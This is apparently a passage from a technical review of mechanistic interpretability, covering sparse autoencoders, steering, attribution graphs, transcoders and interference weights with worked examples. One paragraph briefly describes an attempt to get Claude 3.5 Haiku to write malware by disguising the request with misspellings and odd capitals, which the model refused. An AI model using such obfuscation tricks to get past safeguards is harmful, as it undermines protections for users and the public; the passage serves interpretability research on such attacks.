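The full version was almost perfectly reproducible on synthetic data. On Pythia-160M, it reconstructed the activations best but was the least reproducible of the four. The same happened on an image model. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to difficulties in training. Another possible explanation is that a language model's activations, unlike the synthetic data, aren't sums of a few features from a fixed list. These experiments can't distinguish between the two explanations.

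Nelson and colleagues call identifiability a "bare minimum" for mechanistic interpretability, because two SAEs that point to different mechanisms can't both be right. But reproducible features can still be the wrong ones, for example if every training run merges two features that usually occur together.

### Learning from differences and from behaviour

Pairs of observations helped disentanglement researchers to rule out mixtures, and they can do the same for language models. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues introduced the sparse shift autoencoder in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*. It encodes the difference between the activations of two texts. If the activations z are a linear function of the concepts c, so that z = Ac, then

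z̃ − z = A(c̃ − c)

and every concept that stays the same cancels out. One of their pairs describes a pretty pink round matte frame and an ugly grey round metallic one. Each description involves five concepts, but only three of them change.

Training minimises the reconstruction error while capping the average number of changed concepts. In practice, the cap applies to the sum of absolute changes, which is easier to optimise. The method recovers the concepts, even correlated ones, up to order and scale if no two of them always change together, the sizes of the changes vary continuously, and the layer has at least as many dimensions as there are changing concepts. Under these conditions, any solution that mixed concepts would need more nonzero changes than the cap permits.

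On pairs of words with two correlated concepts, the method reached an MCC of 0.90 on Gemma-2-2B, compared with 0.58 for a publicly available SAE. The advantage was much smaller on some real datasets, with 0.76 against 0.74 for truthfulness and 0.62 against 0.61 for refusal. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues worked mainly with the model's last layer, where the assumption of linearity has the best support, but a causal graph also needs nodes in earlier layers.

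Goyal and colleagues look only for the concepts that influence a chosen behaviour. In their running example, a language model is given a short biography and predicts whether the person earns a six-figure salary. Its answer depends on the person's occupation and, for occupations with medium incomes, also on gender. The method sorts the answers into classes, such as "probably yes" and "probably no". It assumes that each concept has some pair of classes for which changing that concept alone is necessary and sufficient to move some examples from one class to the other.

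A small layer on top of the model's final activations learns a few coordinates. These coordinates must predict the class through a linear rule for the log probabilities. Each pair of classes must also have two examples, one from each class, that differ in only one coordinate. Goyal and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, the coordinates match the true concepts up to order and scale.

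They tested this on real biographies with simulated answers. With activations from Llama-3.1-8B, the new method had a disentanglement score of 0.86. The two SAE features that best predicted the answers scored at most 0.49, and even two chosen with the help of the concept labels scored at most 0.76. The comparison favours the new method because the simulated answers satisfied its assumptions by design and nobody had trained the SAEs to predict them.

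The method found two coordinates for real refusals by the same model that Goyal and colleagues interpreted as harmfulness and topic. They left steering to future work, so it is unclear whether changing the harmfulness coordinate would make the model refuse.

### Steering features for known concepts

A feature can track a concept closely without giving separate control over it. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Isolation to Entanglement*. They used a grammar to generate 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences, and labelled each for voice, tense, sentiment and domain. For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and about science. They could also control how often positive sentiment and science occurred together in the training data. They trained several kinds of SAE, including sparse shift autoencoders,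 on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

The SAEs scored high on disentanglement because most features responded to only one concept, but low on completeness because each concept was spread over many features. A probe generally needed about ten features to come close to its best performance, so features split even with four simple concepts. Probes trained with labels on the original activations had the highest MCC, at least until the correlation between concepts reached 0.9. Such a probe is therefore probably the better choice when the concepts of interest are known in advance.

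Mueller and colleagues then steered. For each concept value, such as "science" or "past tense", they took the feature whose activation correlated with it most and set it to five times its highest value in the training data. They added the SAE's original reconstruction error back in, so that this error wouldn't count as an effect of steering. A probe on the model's last layer measured how much the log-odds of every concept value changed. Write Sᵢⱼ for the size of the change in concept value j after steering the feature for i. The two ratios are then

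selectivity of feature i = Sᵢᵢ / (sum of Sᵢⱼ over j)

independence of concept value i = Sᵢᵢ / (sum of Sⱼᵢ over j)

where j runs over the values of the other concepts. Suppose that steering the science feature changes the log-odds of science by 3 and those of the voices, tenses and sentiments by a total of 6. Its selectivity is 0.5. If steering the features for those other values changes the log-odds of science by a total of 4, the independence of science is 0.75.

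The table shows the averages, with the best single case in brackets, when the correlation between science and positive sentiment was 0.1.

| SAE | Independence, Pythia-70M | Selectivity, Pythia-70M | Independence, Gemma-2-2B | Selectivity, Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 0.32 (0.53) | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.24 (0.49) | 0.25 (0.36) |
| TopK | 0.60 (0.86) | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.43 (0.65) | 0.45 (0.60) |
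| Sparse shift | 0.42 (0.65) | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.50 (1.67) | 0.37 (0.80) |

These numbers are low partly because each sum covers seven to nine other concept values. A selectivity of 0.29 means that the intended effect was two to three times as large as the average side effect, and 0.84 means six to eight times. Steering mostly had the intended effect, but it also had considerable side effects. The sparse shift autoencoder's guarantee didn't make it more selective than TopK. Correlations in the training data don't explain the side effects either, since several scores were higher when the correlation was 0.9.

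Mueller and colleagues also steered two features at once and compared the result with the sum of their separate effects. The two matched almost exactly, with R² between 0.98 and 1.00, so the features hardly interacted.

### Why separate features can have shared effects

Additive effects and side effects are perfectly compatible. Suppose that later layers compute

science = 3f₁ + f₂

past tense = 2f₁ + 4f₂

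where f₁ is the feature for science and f₂ the feature for the past tense. Raising f₁ by 1 changes science by 3 and past tense by 2. Raising f₂ by 1 changes them by 1 and 4, and raising both changes them by 4 and 6, exactly the sums. Any linear function passes this test, however much it mixes the features. The disentanglement score can't detect the mixing either, because it depends on what activates a feature and not on what the later layers do with it.

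A feature with low selectivity may have a direction that contains traces of other concepts, which would make it a poor node, or it may be a good node with several arrows leading out of it. For example, scientific writing often uses the passive voice, so an active science feature in a language model might reasonably make the passive more likely. Measuring only the final output can't distinguish these cases. Setting a feature to five times its maximum may also produce effects that never occur in normal use.

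Another possibility is that the features that best detect a concept are not the ones that control it. Mueller and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the two groups barely overlap. They repeated the experiment with features chosen by gradients, which estimate each feature's effect on the output. The effects were larger but selectivity was slightly lower, so choosing different features didn't solve the problem.

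The choice of features can still greatly change the size of an effect. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), removing a direction found by a probe changed a model's behaviour on 18.1% of test statements. Ablating the 16 SAE features most closely aligned with that direction changed it on 6.8%, and ablating 16 features that were both aligned with the direction and important according to their gradients changed it on 12.1%.

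### Matched features that never activate

A dictionary entry can point in exactly the right direction and still never activate when its supposed concept is present. Bal looked for such cases in a toy network that stores 22 features in eight dimensions. For each true feature, Bal found the dictionary entry with the most similar direction, then ablated that entry and steered with it.

Bal's experiment supports a weaker claim than the abstract's, which is that up to 77% of the features that passed a similarity threshold of 0.90 in a degraded SAE were "causally inert". The 77% is 17 of all 22 best matches, whether or not they passed the threshold, and Bal identifies only one of the 17 as having passed. Bal deliberately chose a poor SAE, with 13 active features per input where four worked best. SAEs with these settings recovered an average of 11% of the features at that threshold, or two or three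 out of 22. In all 17 cases, the matched entry never activated when its feature was present alone, so ablation had nothing to remove.

Bal later retrained both SAEs with tighter control over randomness. In the poor SAE, 18 of the 22 features passed the threshold, and three of those 18 had entries that never activated. In the good one, all 22 passed, and two had inactive entries. The poor SAE's jump from two or three passes to 18 suggests that the exact rates depend heavily on the training run.

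The five matches in the second experiment were inactive because the toy network had stored some pairs of features in opposite directions, and the SAE had learned one entry for each pair. Bal's similarity score ignores signs, so the entry counted as a match for both features, but ReLU let it activate for only one of them. Steering along the entry in the negative direction still worked, and in one case it moved the intended output 310 times as much as the other outputs on average. These entries could therefore be used to control the feature they didn't activate for, but not to detect it. Allowing negative values, as Nelson and colleagues do, would let one entry respond to both features, but the node would then have two meanings, depending on its sign.

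Bal also checked a public SAE for GPT-2-small against 83 concepts, with the threshold lowered to 0.5. Seven concepts passed, and one of them had an entry that never activated. Seven is too few to estimate how common the problem is in language models, but checking for it only requires running some inputs that contain the concept and seeing whether the entry activates.

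## Tracing which features affect which

Steering a feature and measuring the output shows the feature's total effect on the output, but not which later features it acts through. Researchers draw the arrows of a graph by estimating how much each feature contributes to each later one. They usually do this for one prompt or one task at a time, because one feature can affect another strongly on some inputs and not at all on others.

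### Virtual weights and attributions

A network has no single weight between a feature in layer 3 and a feature in layer 10. The earlier feature adds its decoder direction to the residual stream, and the later one reads the stream along its encoder direction. Multiplying everything on the path between them gives a virtual weight:

w = e · (M d)

Here d is the earlier feature's decoder vector, e is the later feature's encoder vector, and M is the product of any matrices between them. If the earlier feature's output simply stays in the residual stream, M leaves it unchanged, and the virtual weight is the dot product of e and d. The attribution of an edge is the earlier feature's contribution on a particular input:

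attribution = (activation of the earlier feature) × w

Suppose a made-up model has a two-dimensional residual stream and three features, for "Dallas", for Texas, and for saying "Austin". The Dallas feature has the decoder (1, 0.5). The Texas feature has the encoder (1, 1), a bias of −1 and the decoder (0, 2). The "say Austin" feature has the encoder (0.2, 0.6) and no bias. If the Dallas feature has activation 2, the Texas feature has activation 2 × 1.5 − 1 = 2, and the edges are as follows:

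| Edge | Virtual weight | Activation of the earlier feature | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas → Texas | 1.5 | 2 | 3.0 |
| Dallas → say Austin | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Texas → say Austin | 1.2 | 2 | 2.4 |

The activation of "say Austin" is 1.0 + 2.4 = 3.4. Ablating the Texas feature lowers it by 2.4, which is exactly the attribution of the edge from Texas to "say Austin". If we ablate the Dallas feature instead, adding up both paths gives a predicted drop of 2 × (0.5 + 1.5 × 1.2) = 4.6, but the real drop is 3.4 because the ReLU keeps the Texas feature from going below zero. Attributions are exact for direct effects, but a calculation through several features can be wrong when the intervention is large.

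If the two features are on different tokens, an attention head has to carry the information between them. M is then the matrix the head applies to the vectors it carries, multiplied by the attention weight, the share of the head's attention that goes to the earlier token. If the head copies vectors unchanged, the virtual weight from Dallas to Texas falls from 1.5 to 0.75 on a prompt where the attention weight is 0.5, and to 0.15 on one where it is 0.1.

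Feedforward layers, usually called MLPs, are harder to handle. If an MLP lies between two features, no fixed matrix connects them, so researchers replace w with a gradient, the rate at which the later feature changes with the earlier one. For example, if the later feature is 3 × ReLU(f − 0.9), where f is the earlier feature's activation, the gradient is 3 when f = 2 and zero when f = 0.5. The graph therefore has an arrow between the two features for the first input but not for the second.

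### Sparse feature circuits

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used gradients to find the features and arrows behind a whole task. One of their tasks was making verbs agree with their subjects. They compared pairs of inputs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and measured m, the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". They needed the indirect effect on m of changing each feature's activation from its value on the first input, a_first, to its value on the second, a_second. Measuring this directly takes a separate run of the model for every feature. Attribution patching estimates it from the gradient instead:

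effect ≈ (gradient of m with respect to a) × (a_second − a_first)

This takes only two forward passes, one for each input, and one backward pass to compute the gradients (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026, *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*).

The estimate can be poor if the gradient changes along the way. Suppose m = 3 × ReLU(f − 0.9) and f goes from 2 to 0. The true effect is −3.3, but attribution patching gives 3 × (−2) = −6. Marks and colleagues therefore used a method called integrated gradients, which in their case averaged the gradient over ten points between the two values. Here, five of the ten gradients are 3 and five are 0, so the estimate is 1.5 × (−2) = −3. In the models they tested, plain attribution patching was accurate for most nodes but underestimated effects in the earliest layers.

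SAEs don't reconstruct activations perfectly. Marks and colleagues (2024) reported in an earlier version of their paper that the errors made up 1–15% of the variance in the activations of Pythia-70M. They kept each error as an extra node in the graph, so that the features and errors together add up to the model's real activations. The error nodes show how much of an effect the features don't account for, but each one is a whole vector with no interpretation.

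The circuit contains only the nodes whose estimated effect, averaged over many examples, exceeded a threshold. Edges were filtered in a similar way. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit that explains less of the model's behaviour.

They measured how much a circuit C explains by setting every node outside it to its average value:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here M is the full model, and ∅ is the model with every node set to its average. If m is 3 for M, 0.5 for ∅ and 2 for the circuit, the faithfulness is (2 − 0.5)/(3 − 0.5) = 0.6. The completeness test applies the same formula to everything outside the circuit, so the ideal score is zero.

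About 100 nodes explained most of Pythia-70M's performance, and about 500 explained most of Gemma-2-2B's. When the nodes were neurons, explaining half of the performance took around 1,500 for Pythia-70M and 50,000 for Gemma-2-2B. Ablating a few of the circuit's features eliminated the models' ability to do the task, while eliminating it by ablating neurons took hundreds or thousands of them.

The comparison is somewhat biased in favor of the features, because one error node can contain far more information than one neuron. Removing the error nodes from the residual stream severely disrupted the models. Marks and colleagues also excluded the first third of each circuit from these tests, because early features often respond to particular words, and the test sentences used different words.

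The circuits they examined by hand were smaller still. For sentences like "The girls that the teacher sees have", they studied circuits of 86 nodes in Pythia-70M and 223 in Gemma-2-2B, each with a faithfulness of only 0.21. Both circuits contained features that detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs. Other features detected the boundaries of the middle clause, which helped carry the subject's number to the end of that clause. This is a sensible account of how the models make verbs agree with distant subjects, but it covers only about a fifth of the behaviour.

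### Removing irrelevant features from a classifier

Marks and colleagues also used their circuits to change how a classifier generalises, with a method they call SHIFT. They trained classifiers on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B to distinguish professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifiers could do the task by detecting gender. The researchers then found a circuit for each classifier, looked at what each feature responded to and promoted, and ablated the features that seemed irrelevant to the profession (55 of 67 for Pythia and 43 of 46 for Gemma).

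The table gives accuracy on test data with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. Gender accuracy is how often the prediction matches the person's gender, so 50% is ideal. The worst group is the combination of gender and profession with the lowest accuracy.

| Classifier | Profession, Pythia | Gender, Pythia | Worst group, Pythia | Profession, Gemma | Gender, Gemma | Worst group, Gemma |
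|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% | 67.7% | 81.9% | 18.2% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 51.5% | 50.0% |
| SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% | 95.0% | 52.4% | 92.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% | 95.0% | 50.6% | 93.1% |

For the third row, they retrained the final classification layer on the original biased data, with the irrelevant features still ablated. The resulting classifier did almost as well as one trained on balanced data, which the method never used. Ablating the same number of random features changed almost nothing. Ablating neurons worked poorly even when the researchers used the balanced data to choose them, because the neurons most involved in gender also helped to identify the profession.

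This is good evidence that SAE features can be useful nodes, but little evidence about the arrows between them. The researchers judged each feature by what it responded to and promoted, not by its connections to other features. Gender is also easy to recognise, and people may find it harder to spot an irrelevant signal they have no word for.

### Transcoders

Gradients through an MLP describe one input at a time. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a feature for Polish surnames before an MLP and another feature after it. An intervention on one text may show that the first feature activates the second, but not whether English surnames would also activate it or whether Polish surnames would still do so in another text. Working this out from the weights is hard because the later feature usually combines many neurons,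 each with its own nonlinearity.

A transcoder avoids this by replacing the MLP's neurons. It has the same form as an SAE, but it takes the MLP's input x and tries to predict its output. If TC(x) is the prediction and z₁, z₂ and so on are the feature values, training minimises

loss = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

A feature in one transcoder writes to the residual stream, and a feature in a later transcoder reads from it. The direct connection between them is therefore the dot product of the earlier feature's decoder vector and the later feature's encoder vector, as in the Dallas example. This connection is the same on every input, and only the earlier feature's activation changes.

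This lets researchers learn about a feature without running the model. Dunefsky and colleagues multiplied one feature's encoder vector by the embedding of every token in GPT2-small's vocabulary. The tokens with the highest scores included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that the feature detects Eastern European surnames.

Transcoder features seem to be about as easy to interpret as SAE features. In a blind comparison of 50 of each, 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features showed a clear pattern. But a transcoder only approximates the MLP, and it may predict the right output in a different way than the MLP does.

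### Attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the output of the MLP in that layer and every later one. The predicted output of the MLP in layer L is

ŷ_L = W₁→L a₁ + W₂→L a₂ + … + W_L→L a_L

where a₁ is the list of feature activations in layer 1, and W₁→L contains those features' decoder vectors for layer L.

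Models often repeat the same information in layer after layer, and one cross-layer feature can replace the separate features that represent it in each layer. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph made with an ordinary transcoder for each layer had a path of seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer graph replaced these with features in layer 1 alone. For an example of this kind, the average path from the prompt to the output was 2.3 arrows long with cross-layer features and 3.7 with ordinary transcoders.

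This simplification can also hide real steps in the model's computation. In the graph built from ordinary transcoders, Copenhagen and Denmark features activated each other in turn across several layers. If the model does this too, the cross-layer graph describes the wrong mechanism.

Ameisen and colleagues replaced every MLP in an 18-layer research model with these features. With 10 million features, the resulting "replacement model" predicted the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of prompts. They had chosen prompts on which the original was right but less than 80% confident, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher, though small errors in each layer still add up.

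To explain a particular output, they built a separate "local" replacement model for that prompt, with three changes:

- They added the difference between each MLP's real output and the predicted one, as error nodes with fixed values.
- They kept each head's attention weights at the values they had in the original model.
- They did the same for the numbers by which the model rescales its activations.

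These changes make the direct effects linear. An attention head's output is a weighted sum of vectors from different tokens. Normally the features also influence the weights, but when the weights are held constant, the output is a linear function of the head's input. Rescaling by a constant is also linear, and transcoder features replace the MLP's neurons. The only remaining nonlinearity is each feature's activation function, so the total input to a feature is the sum of its incoming attributions.

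The local model gives exactly the same output as the original on its prompt, but the error nodes guarantee this for any set of features, so the match isn't evidence that the graph is right. Similarly, the rescaling step that made the interactions in GPT2-small so dense is absent from the graph only because it is now a constant.

The nodes of the resulting attribution graph are the active features, the tokens in the prompt, the error nodes and the possible outputs. About a hundred features are active per token, so even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges.

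### Pruning the graph

To find the important nodes, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the attributions and scale them so that the edges into each node add up to 1. With these in a matrix A, the influence of every node on every other, over paths of any length, is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

In the Dallas example, the edge from Dallas to "say Austin" becomes 1.0/3.4 = 0.29, and the edge from Texas to "say Austin" becomes 2.4/3.4 = 0.71. The only edge into Texas comes from Dallas, so it becomes 1. The Texas feature therefore has an influence of 0.71 on "say Austin", and the Dallas feature has an influence of 0.29 + 0.71 × 1 = 1.

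By default, the pruning method keeps the most influential nodes, which together account for 80% of the total influence on the output, then removes the weakest edges in a similar way. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one five-hundredth of the edges. For a prompt about an acronym, the default setting left 55 nodes, while a stricter one left 27 and a looser one left 236. But many pruned graphs still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Since the method ignores whether an input's effect is positive or negative, two strong inputs that cancel each other out both count as important.

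Another way to get a smaller graph is to explain less of the model's computation. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) builds graphs of the difference between a base model and a version trained for reasoning. The nodes represent what the reasoning version adds. The base model's computation is part of the edges, so the graph doesn't explain what the two versions share.

### From Dallas to Austin

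*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using 30 million features. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". The model could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

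The graph contains evidence of both multi-step reasoning and a shortcut. Grouping features with similar roles into "supernodes" revealed one path from Dallas to Texas to "say Austin", and another from "capital" to "say a capital" to "say Austin". The model also used a shortcut that skipped the intermediate step.

They then tested the graph on the original model by setting groups of features to negative multiples of their normal values. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

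In the most convincing test, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the intermediate step. They ran a similar prompt about Oakland to find features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model output "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't explain this, so the model must have used its representation of the state to choose the capital.

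"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" estimates that attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried. The examples it presents are drawn from these successes, and even in them the simplified diagrams cover only a small part of what the model was doing.

### What the interventions can check

Some of these checks are less independent of the graph than they look. An intervention on a cross-layer feature changes the outputs of several MLPs. The researchers hold those outputs at their new values up to a chosen layer and keep the attention weights frozen. Up to that layer, the direct effect of one feature on another comes from the same fixed weights that produced the arrow between them, so the experiment is certain to confirm the arrow. The informative results are the effects after that layer, especially on the model's final output.

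Setting features to zero often isn't enough to change the output, so Ameisen and colleagues use negative values. They suspect that their features capture only part of each mechanism. They also usually try several ranges of layers and report the one with the largest effect, which makes a positive result more likely.

In a more systematic test, they ablated every feature in the graph on 20 prompts and compared the effects on later features with the influence the graph predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72. In another, they made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original model. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers, so a short path in an attribution graph is more trustworthy than a long one.

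There is also some evidence that the arrows are useful for choosing interventions. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies transcoders and attribution graphs to models that generate images. One experiment involved editing several features together to override a model's default colour for an object. Editing features chosen from the graph corrected the colour more often, and destroyed the object less often, than editing features that were merely active at the same time. On one of the models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, editing the features chosen from the graph still destroyed a third of the objects.

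A preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a feature's downstream connections predict whether steering it will change a model's behaviour. If this holds up, the arrows could help identify the features that control a concept, which are often not the ones that best detect it, as the previous section described.

### Errors and missing features

Error nodes have outgoing arrows but no incoming ones, so any path traced back to one ends there. In one case, someone tried to get Claude 3.5 Haiku to write malware by disguising the request with misspellings and odd capital letters, but the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace where the features behind the refusal came from. Transcoders are likely to do worst on unusual text like this, which is a serious drawback for anyone investigating attacks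 on a model.

Attribution graphs also leave out inactive features. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features, which features for familiar people and facts suppress. Explaining why the model answered a question may require knowing what kept the "can't answer" features off, but the graph doesn't show them. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about a known person, Michael Jordan, and an invented one, Michael Batkin.

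### Explaining attention

Freezing the attention weights means the graph shows what information a head moved but not why, and the reason can be the most important part of the computation. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has an arrow from the first "Sally" to the output but doesn't show why the model attended to that word.

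Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in much of this gap. Before the final step that turns scores into attention weights, a head gives each pair of tokens a score based on their residual streams. If both streams are sums of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

score = sum of aᵢ aⱼ (vᵢ · W vⱼ) over all i and j

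Here i runs over the features of the query token, j runs over those of the key token (the one being attended to), v is a feature's direction, and W is a matrix belonging to the head. Biases and reconstruction errors add further terms. With a hundred active features on each token, the sum covers 10,000 pairs, but a few large ones may account for most of the score.

In the Sally example, the important heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature from the first "Sally", but only where these heads computed their attention scores. The model then predicted generic names for aunts. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, they found that the heads attended to the right option because of its "correct answer" feature. The earlier graph had shown only that the model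 answered "B" because of the letter B in the prompt.

The number of possible routes through attention heads between two transcoder features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. To avoid this, Kamath and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream at every layer and drew edges only between neighbouring layers. But the edges through MLPs are then gradients again, so they are no longer linear and may apply only to the particular prompt. The method also explains each attention score separately, although the attention a token receives also depends on the scores of other tokens.

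Work on this problem has continued in 2026. The research group OpenMOSS has built "complete replacement models" with sparse features for attention as well as for MLPs. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features and graphs, can use these models to produce graphs for Qwen3-1.7B that show which pairs of features lead an attention node to attend to a token. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) instead takes the space in which an attention head compares tokens and divides it into a few interpretable parts. A token gets a high score when, within one of these parts, its features line up with those of the token attending to it.

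### One prompt at a time

An attribution graph describes a single prompt, and a similar prompt may use different features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each "say during" feature covered only some of the contexts, and features became more specific as the dictionary grew.

This is another case of feature splitting, which is why the researchers need supernodes. They tried to group features automatically, but no method worked well enough for all their purposes, so they grouped them by hand, which takes a lot of work and leaves room for subjective choices. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses language models to label and group the nodes, and tests this on 15 reference graphs from one model. Its grouping ignores each feature's layer, its position in the prompt and the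 arrows between features, so it could put two features together even if they play different parts in the computation.

Better tools have made it easier to produce many graphs. *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) is an open library for finding feature circuits, and *CLT-Forge* (2026) is a library for cross-layer transcoders and their graphs. Training the features still takes the most compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with two million features for a 2-billion-parameter model would take about 210 hours on an H100, a chip for training AI. Training one with five million features for a 9-billion-parameter model would take about 3,800 hours.

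Marks and colleagues average over many prompts to get a graph for a task, but this can combine separate mechanisms in one graph. They automatically sorted text into thousands of groups and found a circuit for each. One group seemed to be about continuing numbered sequences. Its circuit contained both general features for "what comes next" and features that copy from earlier patterns, such as "A3 … A", and the average doesn't show which mechanism the model used on a given text.

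A graph that holds for every prompt would have to rely on the part of each edge that doesn't change between prompts. For two transcoder features on the same token, that part is the virtual weight through the residual stream, which depends only on the trained weights. But millions of features share the stream, so nearly every pair has a nonzero virtual weight, and many of these are interference weights, which don't help the model do anything.

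## Connections in the weights that do no useful work

Interference weights are the main obstacle to a graph that holds for every prompt. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) explain in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that avoiding them was the main reason Anthropic's researchers began drawing graphs for single prompts.

### Five features in two dimensions

Interference weights arise because there are more features than dimensions in the residual stream. Suppose the stream has two dimensions, and five features in one layer should each activate one partner in the next. The features write along directions 72 degrees apart, like the corners of a regular pentagon, and each partner reads along the direction its feature writes. The virtual weight between a feature and a partner is then the cosine of the angle between their directions. From feature 1 to the five partners, the weights are

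1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31

and the other features follow the same pattern. Five of the 25 virtual weights are useful and the other 20 are interference. No choice of directions in a plane could make those 20 zero while keeping the useful five, so the problem remains even when researchers have found exactly the right features.

The unwanted weights usually do no harm if features are rarely active together. Suppose every partner has a bias of −0.31. If only feature 1 is active, with activation 1, its partner has activation 0.69 and ReLU keeps the others at zero. But if features 1 and 3 are both active, each of their partners receives 1 − 0.81 − 0.31 = −0.12 and stays off, while partner 2 receives 0.31 + 0.31 − 0.31 = 0.31 and turns on even though feature 2 is inactive.

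A note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) works out what happens when there is also a weight matrix between the two layers. A useful weight from feature i to feature j then adds an unwanted amount to the weight from k to l:

(useful weight) × (overlap of i and k) × (overlap of j and l)

If both overlaps are −0.81, a useful weight of 1 creates an unwanted weight of 0.65. Two negative overlaps can therefore produce a strong positive connection between unrelated features.

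### Toy networks with known connections

Olah, Turner and Conerly trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and recover them. The ideal graph has 100 arrows, one from each feature to its own output, but each network has 10,000 virtual weights. When they trained a second network from a different random seed, the useful weights were clearly positive in both, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other.

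In real models, useful weights and interference weights overlap in size. To reproduce this, the researchers trained a model to compress 128 features into 16 dimensions and learn a more complicated pattern of connections. The features formed eight groups of 16, with about a tenth of the possible connections present within each group and none between groups. Roughly 205 of the 16,384 virtual weights were therefore real connections, and a threshold on size no longer separated them from the interference weights.

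The researchers considered two definitions of interference. One compares each weight with the weight in an ideal network that has no superposition. The other removes each weight and measures how much worse the network performs. Both require too much computation for a large model, so the researchers also tried measures that require less, such as a weight's average contribution when its target is active.

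Removing one weight at a time can be misleading. If two weights of 0.5 and −0.5 always cancel, removing only one harms the network, but removing both does not. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) raised the problem of such joint effects in *Matryoshka attribution* and replicated the second toy network with one small change. They trained a score for every virtual weight so that the network would perform well with only its top-scoring weights, however many were kept. These scores identified the real connections much better than the measures that take little compute. The network performed better with the lowest-scoring weights removed than with all its weights.

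### Expanding a one-layer transformer

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference in a one-layer transformer trained on ordinary English text and code. The model has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, a residual stream of 256 dimensions and about 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features and kept the transcoder's error as a separate correction. They then calculated every virtual weight between inputs (the 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions in the text), features and outputs.

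| From | To | Virtual weights |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Output tokens | 21.0 million |
| Inputs | Features | 21.0 million |
| Features | Output tokens | 16.8 million |
| Inputs, through four attention heads | Output tokens | 83.9 million |
| Inputs, through four attention heads | Features | 83.9 million |
| Inputs | Inputs (the heads' attention scores) | 104.9 million |

The total is about 331 million, more than a hundred times the number of parameters. The graph includes the weights between inputs, and therefore the attention scores, so unlike an attribution graph, it doesn't hold the attention weights constant.

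One example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, which the model can complete by predicting "E" after the token "IN". The score for each possible next token, called its logit, is the sum of contributions from the current token and position, from attention and from the MLP. These three contributions are highest for " Mrs", "ely" and "ATION", respectively, but all three are fairly high for "E".

The largest virtual weight from "IN" to any output goes to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight is large because thousands of tokens have to share 256 dimensions. If training had adjusted the virtual weights directly, nothing would have made it large.

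### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues measured two things about a virtual weight. Its effectiveness is how much it changes the model's output probabilities, whether for better or worse. For a weight w that leads directly to an output token, they estimate it as

effectiveness = ½ w² × average of s² p(1 − p)

where s is the activation at the start of the arrow and p is the probability that the model gives to the token at the end.

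Helpfulness is how much the loss rises on average when the weight is removed. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct next token, and its unit is the nat. Removing the weight lowers the token's logit by sw, so on a single prediction the loss changes by

ln(1 − p(1 − e^(−sw))) + (sw if this token is the correct one, otherwise 0)

A positive average means that the weight is helpful, and a negative one that it is harmful. Here are two made-up weights from "IN", averaged over the places where "IN" occurs:

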